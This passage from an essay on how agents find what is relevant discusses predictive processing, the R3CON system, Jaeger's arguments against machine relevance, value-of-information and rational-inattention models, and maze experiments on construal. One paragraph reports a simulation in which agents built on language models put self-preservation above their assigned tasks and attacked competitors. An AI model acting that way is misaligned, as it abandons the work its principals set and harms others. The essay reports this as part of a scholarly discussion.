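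This comes close to the idea of a salience failure, and it suggests that knowledgeable and clever people can have such failures. But Vervaeke and Ferraro also describe relevance realization as "simultaneously attentional, affective and motivational". In their view, what people notice depends partly on what they care about. So the theory supports the claim that noticing can go wrong by itself, but it doesn't give a clear way to separate noticing from wanting.

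### Precision weighting

In 2022, Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke tried to make the theory more exact by connecting it to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its model of the world. They argued that the two theories converge on a solution to the frame problem, and that the trade-offs in opponent processing are also trade-offs in how the brain weights its prediction errors.

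The weight on an error is called its precision. As *Consciousness in active inference* explains, precision is the inverse of variance, so an unreliable signal has a low precision:

precision = 1 / σ²

precision-weighted prediction error = (observation − prediction) / σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the signal, or roughly how far off it usually is. In the simplest case, the agent moves its estimate towards the observation by a fraction equal to

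precision of observation / (precision of observation + precision of prediction)

Say a cook thinks an oven is at 180°C, give or take 10 degrees, and a thermometer reads 200. The prediction error is 20 degrees, and the precision of the cook's own belief is 1/10², or 0.01. If the thermometer is usually within 5 degrees, its precision is 0.04, and the cook should move the estimate 80% of the way to the reading, to 196. If it is usually within 20 degrees, its precision is 0.0025, and the cook should move the estimate only 20% of the way, to 184. For the same reading, the weighted error (the prediction error times the thermometer's precision) is 0.8 with the better thermometer and 0.05 with the worse one, a 16-fold difference.

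Researchers in this field often equate adjusting precision with attention. This helps explain why striking objects are so hard to ignore. According to *Attention and distraction in the predictive brain*, strong signals have usually been reliable over a person's lifetime, so the brain gives them high precision by default. If a striking distractor appears predictably during an experiment, the brain can learn that it carries no useful information and reduce its weight.

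Jaeger and colleagues also say that the speed of learning matters, because the agent favours actions and strategies that quickly reduce its prediction errors. In the example of the dinner assistant, the pull to stay is similar.

The obvious objection is that reliability differs from relevance. If you need to know which guests can eat nuts, a half-heard remark about someone's allergy matters a great deal, even though it is unreliable, and a very reliable kitchen clock is no help. *Memory formation as selection* draws the same distinction, but uses "salience" for what is here called relevance.

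### Can active inference fill the gap?

Some philosophers have a fuller proposal, which starts with prior probabilities, or how likely an agent considers something before it looks. These expectations do seem to track relevance to some extent. The proposal's supporters accept that priors aren't enough, so they add prediction errors and precision weighting. They then add active inference, an extension of predictive processing in which the agent also uses its predictions to plan and choose actions.

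The last step helps with the clock, because an agent that predicts the consequences of looking at it can work out that doing so won't improve the menu, however accurate the clock is. But the agent must then decide which consequences to predict, and Dennett's second robot ran out of time doing exactly that.

*What active inference still can't do* (2025), a reply in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, rejects a recent active inference account of relevance, along with earlier attempts, as "explanatorily inadequate". It also concludes that no other framework in cognitive science has solved the problem. This is a strong conclusion, but it is consistent with the difficulties with precision and planning described above.

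Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, gives more specific reasons for doubt, which he takes from Dreyfus. One concerns abduction, or coming up with an explanation that would make sense of the evidence. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes looks at a ventilation shaft and thinks of a snake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, is

probability of a hypothesis given the evidence ∝ prior probability × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true

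This works well for comparing explanations Holmes already has in mind. If he is considering only a gunshot and poisoned food, however, the rule divides all his confidence between those two and gives none to the snake. Supporters can reply that his model of the world contains the snake implicitly, since he knows about snakes and shafts and could combine them when needed. But he could combine his ideas in millions of other ways, so they would still have to explain why he came up with this combination.

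Reynolds's other reasons concern the body and practical skill. An animal grasps that a predator is near, or that a river lies between them, without reasoning about it. He doubts that prediction alone can account for this, and finds that the usual replies tend to concede the point. His argument is plausible for predators and rivers, but it is much less obvious that a body helps an agent spot an allergy note in a calendar.

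Jaeger and colleagues, who include Vervaeke himself, raise a different objection, which is that opponent processing and precision weighting both presuppose an agent that already has goals. In any case, they believe no algorithm could fully capture relevance realization.

### R3CON and Dracula's victims

Computer scientists tried using the theory while philosophers were arguing about it. In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) built R3CON, a system for answering questions about document collections too large for a language model to read at once. They took three design rules from the theory: the system should select information with the task in mind, revise its selection as it learns more, and then organise the information in whatever form suits the task.

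R3CON works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each document along with the question and summarises what the document contributes to the answer.
2. The model reads each document again, this time with the summaries of all the others in view, and writes a new summary. It doesn't see its own earlier summary of that document, which might mislead it.
3. The model designs a structure for the information, such as a table, and goes back to the documents to fill it in.
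4. A coding agent, which can write and run small programs, uses the summaries and the structure to answer the question.

The researchers' main example is the question of how many people Dracula kills in Bram Stoker's novel *Dracula*, both on the voyage to England and during his stay there. The novel consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings, and their writers often don't understand what they are describing. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to the helm of a ship, and the ship's log ends with the captain's plan to tie his hands to the wheel.

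After the first round, the newspaper summary mentions an unnamed dead helmsman, and the log summary leaves the captain alive. In the second round, the model has both summaries and identifies the dead man as the captain. R3CON found all 13 victims, and none of the nine rival systems did. One of them, MemAgent, reads the documents in order and keeps running notes. It had dropped the sailors' deaths from its notes by the time it reached the evidence that Dracula was on board.

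R3CON also did well on two larger tests. It answered 70.64% of questions correctly on CorpusQA, 19.88 percentage points more than the strongest rival, and 37.43% on Loong, a lead of 8.42 points. With a fairly small model, it roughly matched Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5 on CorpusQA (71% against 70%) and cost $439 instead of $1,625.

These results show that selecting information with the task in mind is very useful. Removing the first two steps lowered accuracy by 18.06 points on CorpusQA and 13.47 on Loong, while removing the structure lowered it by only 7.42 and 4.46 points.

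These results are weaker evidence for the theory itself. Theologitis and colleagues report that R3CON loses little accuracy with fewer rounds of reading. It normally uses two, so this presumably means a single round, in which the model summarises each document without access to the others, though it still has all the summaries when it fills in the structure. Re-reading may be essential for puzzles like the captain's death, but most of the average gain seems to come from summarising documents in light of a question, which someone could think of doing without the theory of relevance realization.

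R3CON doesn't use opponent processing either, so its success isn't evidence that opposed tendencies find what is relevant. It also reads every document in full several times, which is feasible for a fixed collection but avoids the original problem of how an agent can ignore most things without examining them. The language model picks out what matters within each document using abilities it gained in training.

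R3CON is also given its question, and a question about how many people Dracula killed directs the model to look for deaths. A request to book a team dinner doesn't mention allergies. If asked whether any guest had a medical condition that affects what they can eat, a system like R3CON would very probably find the note in the calendar. But the dinner assistant would have to think of that question itself, and R3CON has no step for generating questions.

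## Can a machine find things relevant if it has no needs of its own?

Jaeger and colleagues think that living things can solve the relevance problem and that computers never will. They argue first that no algorithm can fully capture how an organism finds what is relevant, and second that nothing can matter to a machine, because a machine does not have to keep itself alive.

The argument about computation does not seem to work. The argument about life may well be right that nothing matters to the machine itself, but a machine could still pick out the facts that matter to a task somebody has given it.

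### The argument about computation

Jaeger and colleagues define an algorithm as a finite set of instructions that a Turing machine could carry out. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program an ordinary computer can, given enough time and memory. The definition of an algorithm covers neural networks as well as hand-written rules.

They also distinguish between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, someone has defined every possible situation and move in advance. Organisms live in a large world, where clues are scarce and ambiguous and problems don't come with a definition. The argument then goes as follows:

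1. Nobody can list in advance all the features of a large world that might matter, partly because there is no end to the ways of dividing the world into features.
2. The relevant features have no property in common that would pick them out.
3. An algorithm could treat the choice of features as an optimization problem, and search a set of options for the best one. But it would first have to decide which options to search. That is another optimization problem, with its own set of options, and so on forever.
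4. An algorithm therefore has to work inside a frame that somebody else supplied.
5. Organisms do find what is relevant, so the way they do it can't be wholly algorithmic.

Vervaeke's *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing* gives a shorter version, close to Dreyfus's regress of contexts. Being kind to your child is different from being kind to a stranger, and no set of rules can fully specify when to apply each rule, so at some point you have to rely on skilled judgment.

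### Lists and shared properties

An algorithm can build descriptions as it goes, so it doesn't need a list of every feature that might matter, which nobody could write. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 strings of 20 words, and a language model can produce any of them, although nobody has ever written most of them down.

Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the vocabulary still fixes the space of possibilities beforehand. They argue similarly that a program that chooses between several frames just has one larger frame. But a bacterium's genes give it a limited set of chemical sensors, and Jaeger and colleagues insist that bacteria realize relevance. If a fixed set of possibilities prevents a program from realizing relevance, it should prevent an individual bacterium from doing so too.

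The lack of a shared property doesn't stop a machine from finding what is relevant either. Winning chess moves have little in common except their effect on the game, yet programs find them. Chess is a small world, so this doesn't show that a program could do the same in a large one, but step 2 gives no reason to think it couldn't.

### Where the regress stops

The regress would also stop organisms from finding anything relevant, unless it ended somewhere. Like Dreyfus's regress, it can end at a mechanism that responds directly to certain features. A bacterium inherits such a mechanism, which makes it swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. According to Jaeger and colleagues, bacteria acquired this ability through trial and error over many generations.

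In a trained network, the weights do the same job as the bacterium's mechanism. Jaeger and colleagues object that in machine learning somebody outside the system supplies the objective. This is true, but the bacterium didn't choose its mechanism either. This difference in origin doesn't show that only one of the mechanisms is algorithmic.

The regress shows that no agent can choose everything it considers by explicit search. Vervaeke's point about rules also suggests that judgment can't consist entirely of consulting rules. But a computer might still do what judgment does by a different method, just as a robot can catch a ball by solving equations, though people catch one without solving any.

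### Completeness and Gödel

Jaeger and colleagues make what they call an "incompleteness argument". They accept that an algorithm could imitate relevance realization, and deny only that it could capture the whole process.

This is a much higher standard than they set for organisms, whose choices only have to be good enough. They point out that a bacterium can follow a trail of sugar into danger. An algorithm that found relevant facts as reliably as a person would also be incomplete, but it would be extremely useful. Similarly, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but engineers still use software that proves this for many of the programs they care about.

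The comparison with Gödel has a similar weakness. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Jaeger and colleagues ask whether it is really surprising, then, that nobody can completely formalize the world. This is an analogy, not a proof. Gödel gave a method for constructing such a statement for any given system. A proof here would need a similar method for constructing, for any given algorithm, a situation in which it must overlook something that an organism would notice. Any algorithm with limited time will miss a crucial fact that takes too long to find, but so would a person.

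Jaeger and colleagues also draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that computation can't fully capture living things because their parts produce one another in a closed loop. But in 2009, Mossio and colleagues showed that the lambda calculus, a formal language with the same power as a Turing machine, can simulate Rosen's model. Jaeger and colleagues accept this result. They reply that a simulated loop doesn't physically build anything, and that the issue is whether anyone can formalize organisms, not whether organisms are computable. This makes their argument easier to defend, but it also makes it much harder to conclude that there is anything useful a computer can't do.

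In *Closing the Loop* (2024), Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson reply that Jaeger and colleagues define computation too narrowly. They agree that no Turing machine could represent life, but they think networks of communicating automata could, and that such networks could in theory compute things that Turing machines can't. Nobody is known to have built a device that can do this, so their reply would not exempt existing AI systems from the original argument.

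### The argument from life and mortality

The argument about life is independent of all this:

1. A fact is relevant only in relation to a goal.
2. The goal has to be the agent's own. Otherwise, the fact matters only to whoever set the goal.
3. Only something that makes and maintains itself, and can die, has goals of its own.
4. Machines don't make themselves, and people give them their goals, so nothing is relevant to a machine.

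The third step relies on autopoiesis, or self-manufacture. A cell makes its own proteins and membranes, and these maintain the conditions in which it can make more. If the process stops, the cell dies. This gives every organism at least one goal, to stay alive. Jaeger and colleagues think all motivation ultimately comes from this fragility, and that something that can't be damaged has no reason to act.

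Jaeger (2023) applies the argument to language models in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He thinks a program's entire world consists of its instructions, computing environment and data, all of which are well defined. In such a world "nothing and everything is relevant at the same time". He and his colleagues later wrote that algorithms "never even encounter" the problem of relevance. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

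Some other researchers share his view of current systems. In *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models don't meet the conditions for being autonomous agents. The models depend on people for their upkeep, and the loss function that shapes them comes from outside.

Jaeger's claim conflates two meanings of "relevant". A fact can be relevant to a task, and it can matter to someone. A colleague's nut allergy is relevant to booking a safe dinner, whoever set the task. A human assistant booking a dinner he won't attend also gets his goal from somebody else. He has needs of his own, but being hungry or afraid of death doesn't help him find the allergy note in the calendar. An AI agent has to search the same calendar, and the colleague may fall ill if it misses the note. The agent therefore faces the relevance problem even if it doesn't care about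 the answer, and the assistant that recommended macarons failed to solve it.

The link between survival and goals is also fairly loose in organisms. People care about chess puzzles and about strangers on other continents. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that nobody fully understands how the norm of staying alive relates to other norms. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice in nature by its benefit to offspring, relatives or other members of the species. If so, natural selection gave these organisms goals that can conflict with their own survival.

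Some accounts of agency are less demanding. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe one by Patrick Butlin, who counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose actions that help achieve a goal over several steps. Many agents built on language models arguably qualify. Butlin reserves the word "desire" for systems that meet further conditions, including acquiring a coherent set of goals through learning. Most of these agents don't meet that condition because designers specify their goals. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, require more for agency than Butlin does, since even a thermostat or a hurricane can look goal-directed. But they object to treating agency as a "primitive gift of life", and they don't think that having an internal purpose is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

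Needs might not help an AI system notice the right things either. *OpenLife* (Masumori, 2026) cites a simulation in which agents built on language models had to survive on scarce resources. They sometimes put self-preservation above their assigned tasks, and even attacked competitors. Jaeger would probably call this mimicry of human behaviour. Whatever the explanation, an assistant that behaved this way might pay less attention to a colleague's allergy.

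### Is everything a network learns already in its data?

In response to the suggestion that networks learn for themselves what matters, Jaeger says that the correlations a network finds are "fully precoded in the data", even if people can't see them.

This could mean that the data and the training procedure together determine what the network learns. That is more or less true, but the axioms of geometry determine its theorems in the same way, and somebody still has to find the theorems. Jaeger's argument depends on the stronger claim that the data already contain the selection, so the network doesn't have to make one.

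An experiment that Millière and Buckner describe counts against the stronger claim. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it the board. Others could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they changed this activity to "flip" a square, the network's next move changed to fit the altered board. The lists of moves implied the positions, but the network had to work them out. Later research suggests that it uses many partly conflicting rules of thumb rather than one consistent model of the board, but nobody had put those rules in the data either.

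Millière and Buckner warn against a "redescription fallacy", the mistake of treating the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what it does. Training keeps internal states that contribute to success, and Millière and Buckner think this history can give a state a function, as evolution can in an animal. A state with a function can also be wrong. For example, if a network's internal state marks a singular noun as plural, the network may produce the wrong verb form.

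Othello is a small world, and Millière and Buckner say it is more controversial whether ordinary language models track the structure of the real world in this way. But "precoded" is not a good reason to think they can't.

### Artificial agents with concerns of their own

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) take a middle position in *The Problem of Meaning*. They agree with Jaeger that things are relevant to an agent because of its needs and concerns, but they think engineers might be able to build agents with concerns of their own, and that mathematics could help.

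Because it is very hard to build a robot with a metabolism, some researchers focus on "sensorimotor autonomy", meaning patterns of sensing and moving that keep themselves going, somewhat as a habit does when each repetition makes the next more likely. A robot with such habits would have something to maintain, and events could be good or bad for it.

Their proposed tool is the free energy principle, which underlies active inference. An agent's surprise at what it senses is

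surprise = −ln p

where *p* is the probability that its model gives to that observation. Free energy is a quantity that is never lower than surprise and is easier to calculate. Say a simulated bacterium's model gives a probability of 0.9 to sensing sugar and 0.1 to sensing none. Its surprise is about 0.11 if it finds sugar and 2.30 if it doesn't. If it chooses actions that it expects to keep free energy low, it will tend to swim towards sugar, so the expectation works like a need. Kiverstein and colleagues cite a simulation in which an artificial bacterium learned to behave in roughly this way.

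In my example, of course, the modeller chose the 0.9, so Jaeger could say that the need still came from outside. Kiverstein and colleagues want it to come from the agent's own history instead, and they discuss two objections to using the free energy principle for this:

- Organisms change permanently as they develop and learn, but critics argue that a system which keeps returning to a steady state forgets its history.
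- An agent has to act on its surroundings more than they act on it, but critics argue that the mathematics applies only when the influence is symmetrical.

They reply that the principle is general enough to describe, at least approximately, systems that never settle into one stable pattern, and that such systems could retain their history. They add that, as far as they know, nobody had yet built the models. López-Díaz and Gershenson are more cautious. They point out that this kind of mathematics can also describe pendulums and candles, so it can't identify which systems have norms of their own.

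The middle position could at least be tested. Engineers could build two similar robots, give only one of them habits to maintain, and see which is better at noticing what matters to the same task in unfamiliar surroundings.

### Research work in 2026

AI systems have solved several famous problems in mathematics, but this is fairly weak evidence against Jaeger. Finding a proof requires picking out useful ideas from an enormous number of useless ones. But somebody had already precisely defined each problem and what would count as a solution, and Jaeger accepts that algorithms can solve well-defined problems.

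Research tasks are a better test because they are usually much less well specified. Someone investigating a strange experimental result must decide which files, settings and earlier results to look at. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents are speeding up AI research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours.

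According to Udinmwen, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Checking a training run mostly means noticing that something has gone wrong, though the warning signs are often familiar. The coding failures are harder to interpret, because an agent may have overlooked something or been unable to write the code.

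These figures are hard to reconcile with Jaeger's claim that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous, ill-defined problems. He could call the successes mimicry, since he allows that algorithms may outperform people at specific tasks. But if mimicry is enough to complete almost half of these research tasks, calling an algorithm a mimic tells us very little about what it will overlook.

Researchers had already decided what was worth investigating, so the figures don't show that the agents could have chosen the tasks themselves. Udinmwen reports OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development". An agent that can find the cause of a strange result when asked might never have thought to investigate it unprompted.

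## Can an agent work out what is relevant from its goal alone?

Economists and computer scientists have defined relevance precisely enough to calculate it. By their definitions, a fact is relevant if learning it would help the agent achieve its goal, and it is worth looking up if that help outweighs the resources needed to find it. Relevance then seems to follow from the goal. If so, developers could give an agent the right goal, make it good at calculating, and expect it to notice the right things.

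The definitions are sound, but an agent needs more than a goal to apply them. It also needs a way to represent the relevant things, and correct beliefs about how much they vary and how much effort it takes to check them. An agent with a false belief about what varies can ignore something vital without making any error in its calculations.

### What a fact is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing:

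value of information = E[score of the best option after learning it] − score of the best option now

Here E is the average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. The idea comes from Ronald Howard's work in the 1960s on the value of reducing uncertainty.

The assistant is choosing between a convenient restaurant with nut sauces (9 points) and a safe grill (7 points). If the calendar contains a note about a nut allergy, the nut restaurant's score is −11 instead. The assistant hasn't opened the calendar and thinks there is a 5% chance of such a note. The nut restaurant therefore has an expected score of 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × (−11) = 8, so the assistant would book it without looking. If it looks, it will book the nut restaurant 95% of the time and the grill 5% of the time, for an average of 8.9. Opening the calendar therefore raises the expected score by 0.9 points.

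If the assistant instead thinks the chance of a note is only 0.1%, opening the calendar is worth 0.018 points, a fiftieth as much. If opening it carries a penalty of 0.1 points, the assistant should look in the first case but not in the second, although it cares just as much about its colleague's health in both.

What information is relevant depends on the agent's options as well as its goal, because information is useful only if it could change the agent's choice. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Learning either value lowers the agent's utility by 0.2. Even at its worst, B beats A's average of 0, so learning B's value alone would not change the choice. The agent should check A, which could turn out to be worth more than B's average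 of 1. But if the agent also has a third option worth exactly 1, with the same goal and the same facts about A and B, it should check B first, because it could switch to the third option if B turned out to be worth 0.25.

### What a thought is worth

An agent can also treat its own thinking as a way of getting information. In 1968, James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve a decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed this into a general theory and used it to control the search of a program that played Othello. In its simplest form, the value of a computation is:

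value of computation = E[score of the best option after the computation] − score of the best option now − cost of the computation

The agent performs whichever computation has the highest value. When no computation has positive value, it stops thinking and acts. This rule clearly answers what Fodor called Hamlet's problem, which is when to stop thinking.

Hay and colleagues proved that the average number of computations an ideal agent performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing everything about the restaurants would be worth 0.9 points and each step of thinking costs 0.1, the agent should take no more than nine steps on average. (It may take more on a particular occasion, and in one of their examples there is no upper limit.)

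The simple formula counts only the benefit of the next computation, so an agent using it tends to stop too early. If two notes matter only in combination, such as one about a colleague's allergy and one about who is coming on Thursday, the formula gives each a value of zero, and the agent reads neither. To avoid this mistake, the agent would have to consider sequences of computations, and there are far more sequences than single computations.

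### The regress

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, because the agent has to consider what it might reveal and how each result would affect its choice. Deciding whether that estimate is worth making takes still more computation. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that choosing computations is "often more difficult" than the original problem. For example, an assistant choosing the best three of its 1,000 notes to read would have to compare every possible set of three, which would take much longer than reading all the notes.

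In practice, agents have to stop the regress with a method that takes little computation. A chess program, for example, may have a rule that limits how far ahead it looks. Such rough estimates can be useful: Hay and colleagues' approximate rules for choosing computations did better than a popular method in tests that included the board game Go.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that draws options at random, favouring those that look good given its past knowledge, and takes the first one that seems good enough, without calculating the value of thinking. The number of options it has to inspect depends on how common good ones are, not on how many there are. The agent can therefore handle a very large set of options, but it will rarely inspect one that it wrongly judges hopeless from past knowledge.

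Russell and Subramanian prefer to judge the agent's whole program instead of each decision about what to think about. A program is "bounded optimal" if no other program that the same machine could run would do better in the same environment. The agent then doesn't have to work out whether each thought is worthwhile, because whatever produced the program has already settled that. This avoids the regress as a bacterium's inherited responses do, but the best program for one environment may do poorly in another.

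Developers have used the value of computation to train language models. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), the reward for a piece of reasoning is

reward = ln(p with the reasoning) − ln(p without it) − γ × length

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and γ is a price per token (a word or part of a word). Say γ is 0.001. If reasoning raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, it is worth up to 588 tokens. If it raises *p* from 0.9 to 0.95, it is worth only 54. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, report that models trained this way reason briefly about easy problems and at greater length about hard ones. This shows that a network can learn to estimate what thinking is worth without calculating it each time. However, the training can teach a model to think about allergies only if allergies affected the correct answers to some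 of the training problems.

An agent that knows how long to think can still fail if it starts with a poor approach. According to Oh and Gobet, language models that commit early to a poor approach seldom recover, which lowers their accuracy by roughly 20%. They propose that a model should assess the task before it starts, but they have not tested this. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies Russell and Wefald's method of weighing the benefit of more thinking against the time it takes to agents that operate software through its screen. These agents have to ration their time for gathering evidence and checking results as well as for reasoning.

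### Rational inattention

Economists came to the same problem because people often respond slowly or not at all to information that is freely available. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, treated a person as a communication channel with a limited capacity. The person's actions can depend on the state of the world only as far as information about it gets through. In the version that is now common, the person chooses what to learn so as to maximise

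E[usefulness of the action] − λ × I(action; state)

where λ is the price of information and I is "mutual information", or how much someone could learn about the state by seeing the action. An assistant that books the same restaurant whatever the calendar contains has an I of zero, so its policy is free. If half of all dinners include a guest with an allergy, and the booking always reveals which ones do, I is one bit.

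Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, apply this to an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. If the employer expects applicants from some group to be bad enough, the best policy is to reject them without reading their applications. This is rational if the expectation is true, but if it is false, the employer will never read the applications that could correct it.

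In its pure form, the theory of rational inattention assumes that people can use their limited attention to get any information they like, including a direct answer to what they should do. This largely assumes away the problem of relevance, because someone else has already worked out which facts bear on the answer. Maćkowiak and colleagues acknowledge that people often can't get information in this ideal form. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining how much attention people give to something than for explaining how they find the facts that deserve attention.

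### Sparse maximization

*A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (Gabaix, 2014) describes an agent that has to divide its attention among separate factors. Thousands of factors might affect how much a person should save, including interest rates in Hungary, and a sensible person ignores almost all of them. Gabaix calls the agent's procedure "sparse maximization" because most factors get exactly zero attention.

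Let x_i be how far factor *i* is from its usual value, and let m_i be the agent's attention to it, from 0 to 1. The agent acts as if the factor's value were m_i x_i. With no attention, it assumes that the factor has its usual value, and with full attention it uses the true one. The procedure has two steps:

1. Choose the attention levels that minimise ½ Σ_i Σ_j (1 − m_i) Λ_ij (1 − m_j) + k Σ_i m_i.
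2. Choose the best action, treating the simplified values as if they were true.

The first part of the sum in step 1 estimates what inattention will cost in bad decisions, and the second is the cost of paying attention, at a price of *k*. The number Λ_ij is

Λ_ij = s_ij × b_i × b_j × |u″|

where s_ij is the covariance of the two factors (for a single factor, its variance), b_i is how much the ideal action changes when factor *i* changes by one unit, and |u″| measures how quickly things get worse as the action moves away from the ideal.

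Gabaix also considers other penalties on attention. If attending to a factor carries a fixed penalty, attention jumps from none to full as the factor becomes more important. If the penalty rises with the square of attention, the agent gives every factor at least a little attention. Only a penalty proportional to attention lets the agent ignore minor factors completely and still adjust its attention smoothly.

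The model also covers choices with a budget. A shopper who isn't watching every price may fill a cart with $101 of goods when she has only $100, then remove things until she can pay. If all prices and her income rise by 10%, she should buy the same goods as before. But if she notices the rise in the price of bread more than the rise in the price of rice, bread will seem to have become relatively expensive, and she will buy less of it.

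Real shoppers seem to give some costs only partial attention. Gabaix cites a study in which people responded to taxes as if m were 0.35, and another in which car buyers gave fuel prices a weight of 0.72. A third study, also of car buyers, could not rule out full attention. These results support the idea that attention comes in degrees, but they don't show that people choose the degree by anything like step 1.

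### An illustration: parking and traffic

Here is a made-up example of how sparse maximization can go wrong. An assistant decides how much earlier than usual a team should leave for dinner, measured in blocks of ten minutes. The ideal answer is the sum of b_i x_i, where x_1 is the extra delay from traffic, x_2 is the extra time needed to park, and both b_1 and b_2 are 1. The loss is half the squared error, and attention m_i costs k m_i, with *k* = 0.5. If the two delays are unrelated, the expected cost of each factor is

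½ b_i² s_i² (1 − m_i)² + k m_i

where s_i² is the variance of x_i. Setting the slope of this to zero gives the best level of attention:

m_i = max(0, 1 − k / (b_i² s_i²))

Traffic delays have a variance of 4, so they typically differ from the usual by about 20 minutes. Parking time has a variance of 0.25, so it typically differs by about five minutes. The assistant should give traffic an attention of 0.875 and ignore parking. Then a stadium opens next to the restaurant, and the variance of the parking time rises to 9, which makes the typical difference about 30 minutes.

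| Factor | Variance | Best attention | Cost per decision with best attention | Cost per decision if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 0.875 | 0.47 | 2 |
| Parking, before the stadium | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Parking, after the stadium | 9 | 0.944 | 0.49 | 4.5 |

If the assistant keeps ignoring parking, it loses 4.5 per decision on that factor. If it readjusted, it would lose about 0.49, including the penalty for attention. Its goal has not changed, and its earlier choice of what to attend to was right at the time. This is a salience failure caused by an outdated belief about what varies.

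The goal does affect the calculation. If a minute of parking delay started to count twice as much, b_2 would be 2, and parking would deserve an attention of 0.5 even before the stadium opened. But the formula multiplies b_i² by s_i², so an agent with the correct goal can still pay too little attention to a variable if it wrongly believes that the variance is tiny.

A better-informed agent would not make this mistake, but ignorance and inattention reinforce each other. An assistant that doesn't know parking matters never looks at it, and so collects no data on it. It may learn that the team keeps arriving at the wrong time, but it still has to work out why.

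### How the agent knows where to look

Gabaix's agent has to know how much each factor varies and how much that factor should affect its action, even for factors it ignores. He suggests that fast, unconscious thinking gives people a sense of which factors are important, and that an agent may choose its attention levels once, in advance, and reuse them in many situations. To avoid the regress, he assumes that the agent uses a simple approximation of its losses when it chooses what to attend to.

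These assumptions are reasonable for an economist predicting what shoppers will do, but they don't explain where the sense of importance comes from, which is most of the relevance problem. Maćkowiak and colleagues also acknowledge that rational inattention is an "as-if" model. They expect it to work best for decisions that people repeat, such as a manager reading hundreds of CVs. Drivers know where to look for traffic signs, but if the car in front bursts a tyre and spins out of control, they are unlikely to pick out exactly the most useful information in time.

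Maćkowiak and colleagues note that their model also works for agents with false beliefs. But these agents make worse mistakes than they would if their attention were unlimited, because the false beliefs also misdirect their attention.

### Mazes and the obstacles people forget

Some of the best evidence that people's goals shape what they notice comes from Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. They call the simplified picture of a situation that a person plans with a "construal". The value of a construal *c* is

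value(c) = U(plan made with c) − |c|

where |c| is the number of causes and effects it includes. U is how well the plan works in the real world, not in the simplified picture. For example, if you plan to drag a coffee table across the room and your construal leaves out the couch, the plan may look perfect until you fall over the couch.

In the experiments, people moved a dot through mazes on an 11 × 11 grid. Each maze had fixed walls in the middle and seven obstacles that changed from maze to maze. The model subtracted one point for each extra step and one for each obstacle included in the construal, so an obstacle was worth including only if knowing about it would save more than one step.

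In the first experiment, 161 people completed 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally less aware of the obstacles that the model left out. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the model's probability of including an obstacle. The result was similar for 162 people who had to plan in advance because the obstacles disappeared after the first step.

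A further experiment gave 156 people mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still affected which route was best. Half of them took a memory test in which they had to say which of two positions had contained an obstacle. They were less accurate and less confident about obstacles they had not needed for planning their route, although all the obstacles had been visible at the time.

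People might remember an obstacle because it is striking or because they passed close to it. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 88 people look at the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and 80 people follow a trail along someone else's route. The model still helped predict what the planners remembered after the researchers controlled for these groups' memories. In another version, people had to hover over obstacles with a mouse to see them, and were more likely to inspect the ones the model included. Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other explanations, such as distance from the route, and it was one of the two most useful predictors on all nine measures.

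This is strong evidence that people's attention depends on what they need for a plan, but it doesn't show how they work out what they need. To find the best construal, the researchers' program made a complete plan for every subset of the obstacles. Seven obstacles have only 128 subsets, but 30 have more than a billion. The program also had to test each plan in the full maze, so it needed complete knowledge of the obstacles it was deciding whether to ignore. Ho and colleagues say the program is not a model of how people think, and they leave open how people find good construals.

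*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same idea to driving, where the construal determines which objects the driver represents, and uses it to infer people's biases from their behaviour. An overtaking driver could represent only the car she is passing. This is simpler than representing the other cars too, but her plan might make her hit another car in the passing lane. The calculation gives the right answer here if whoever performs it knows about that other car.

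### Features that have no price

An agent can calculate the value of information only for questions it can formulate, because the calculation needs a list of possible answers and a probability for each. A robot with no concept of an allergen cannot include a question about allergies, and neither a better goal nor more computing power would let it do so.

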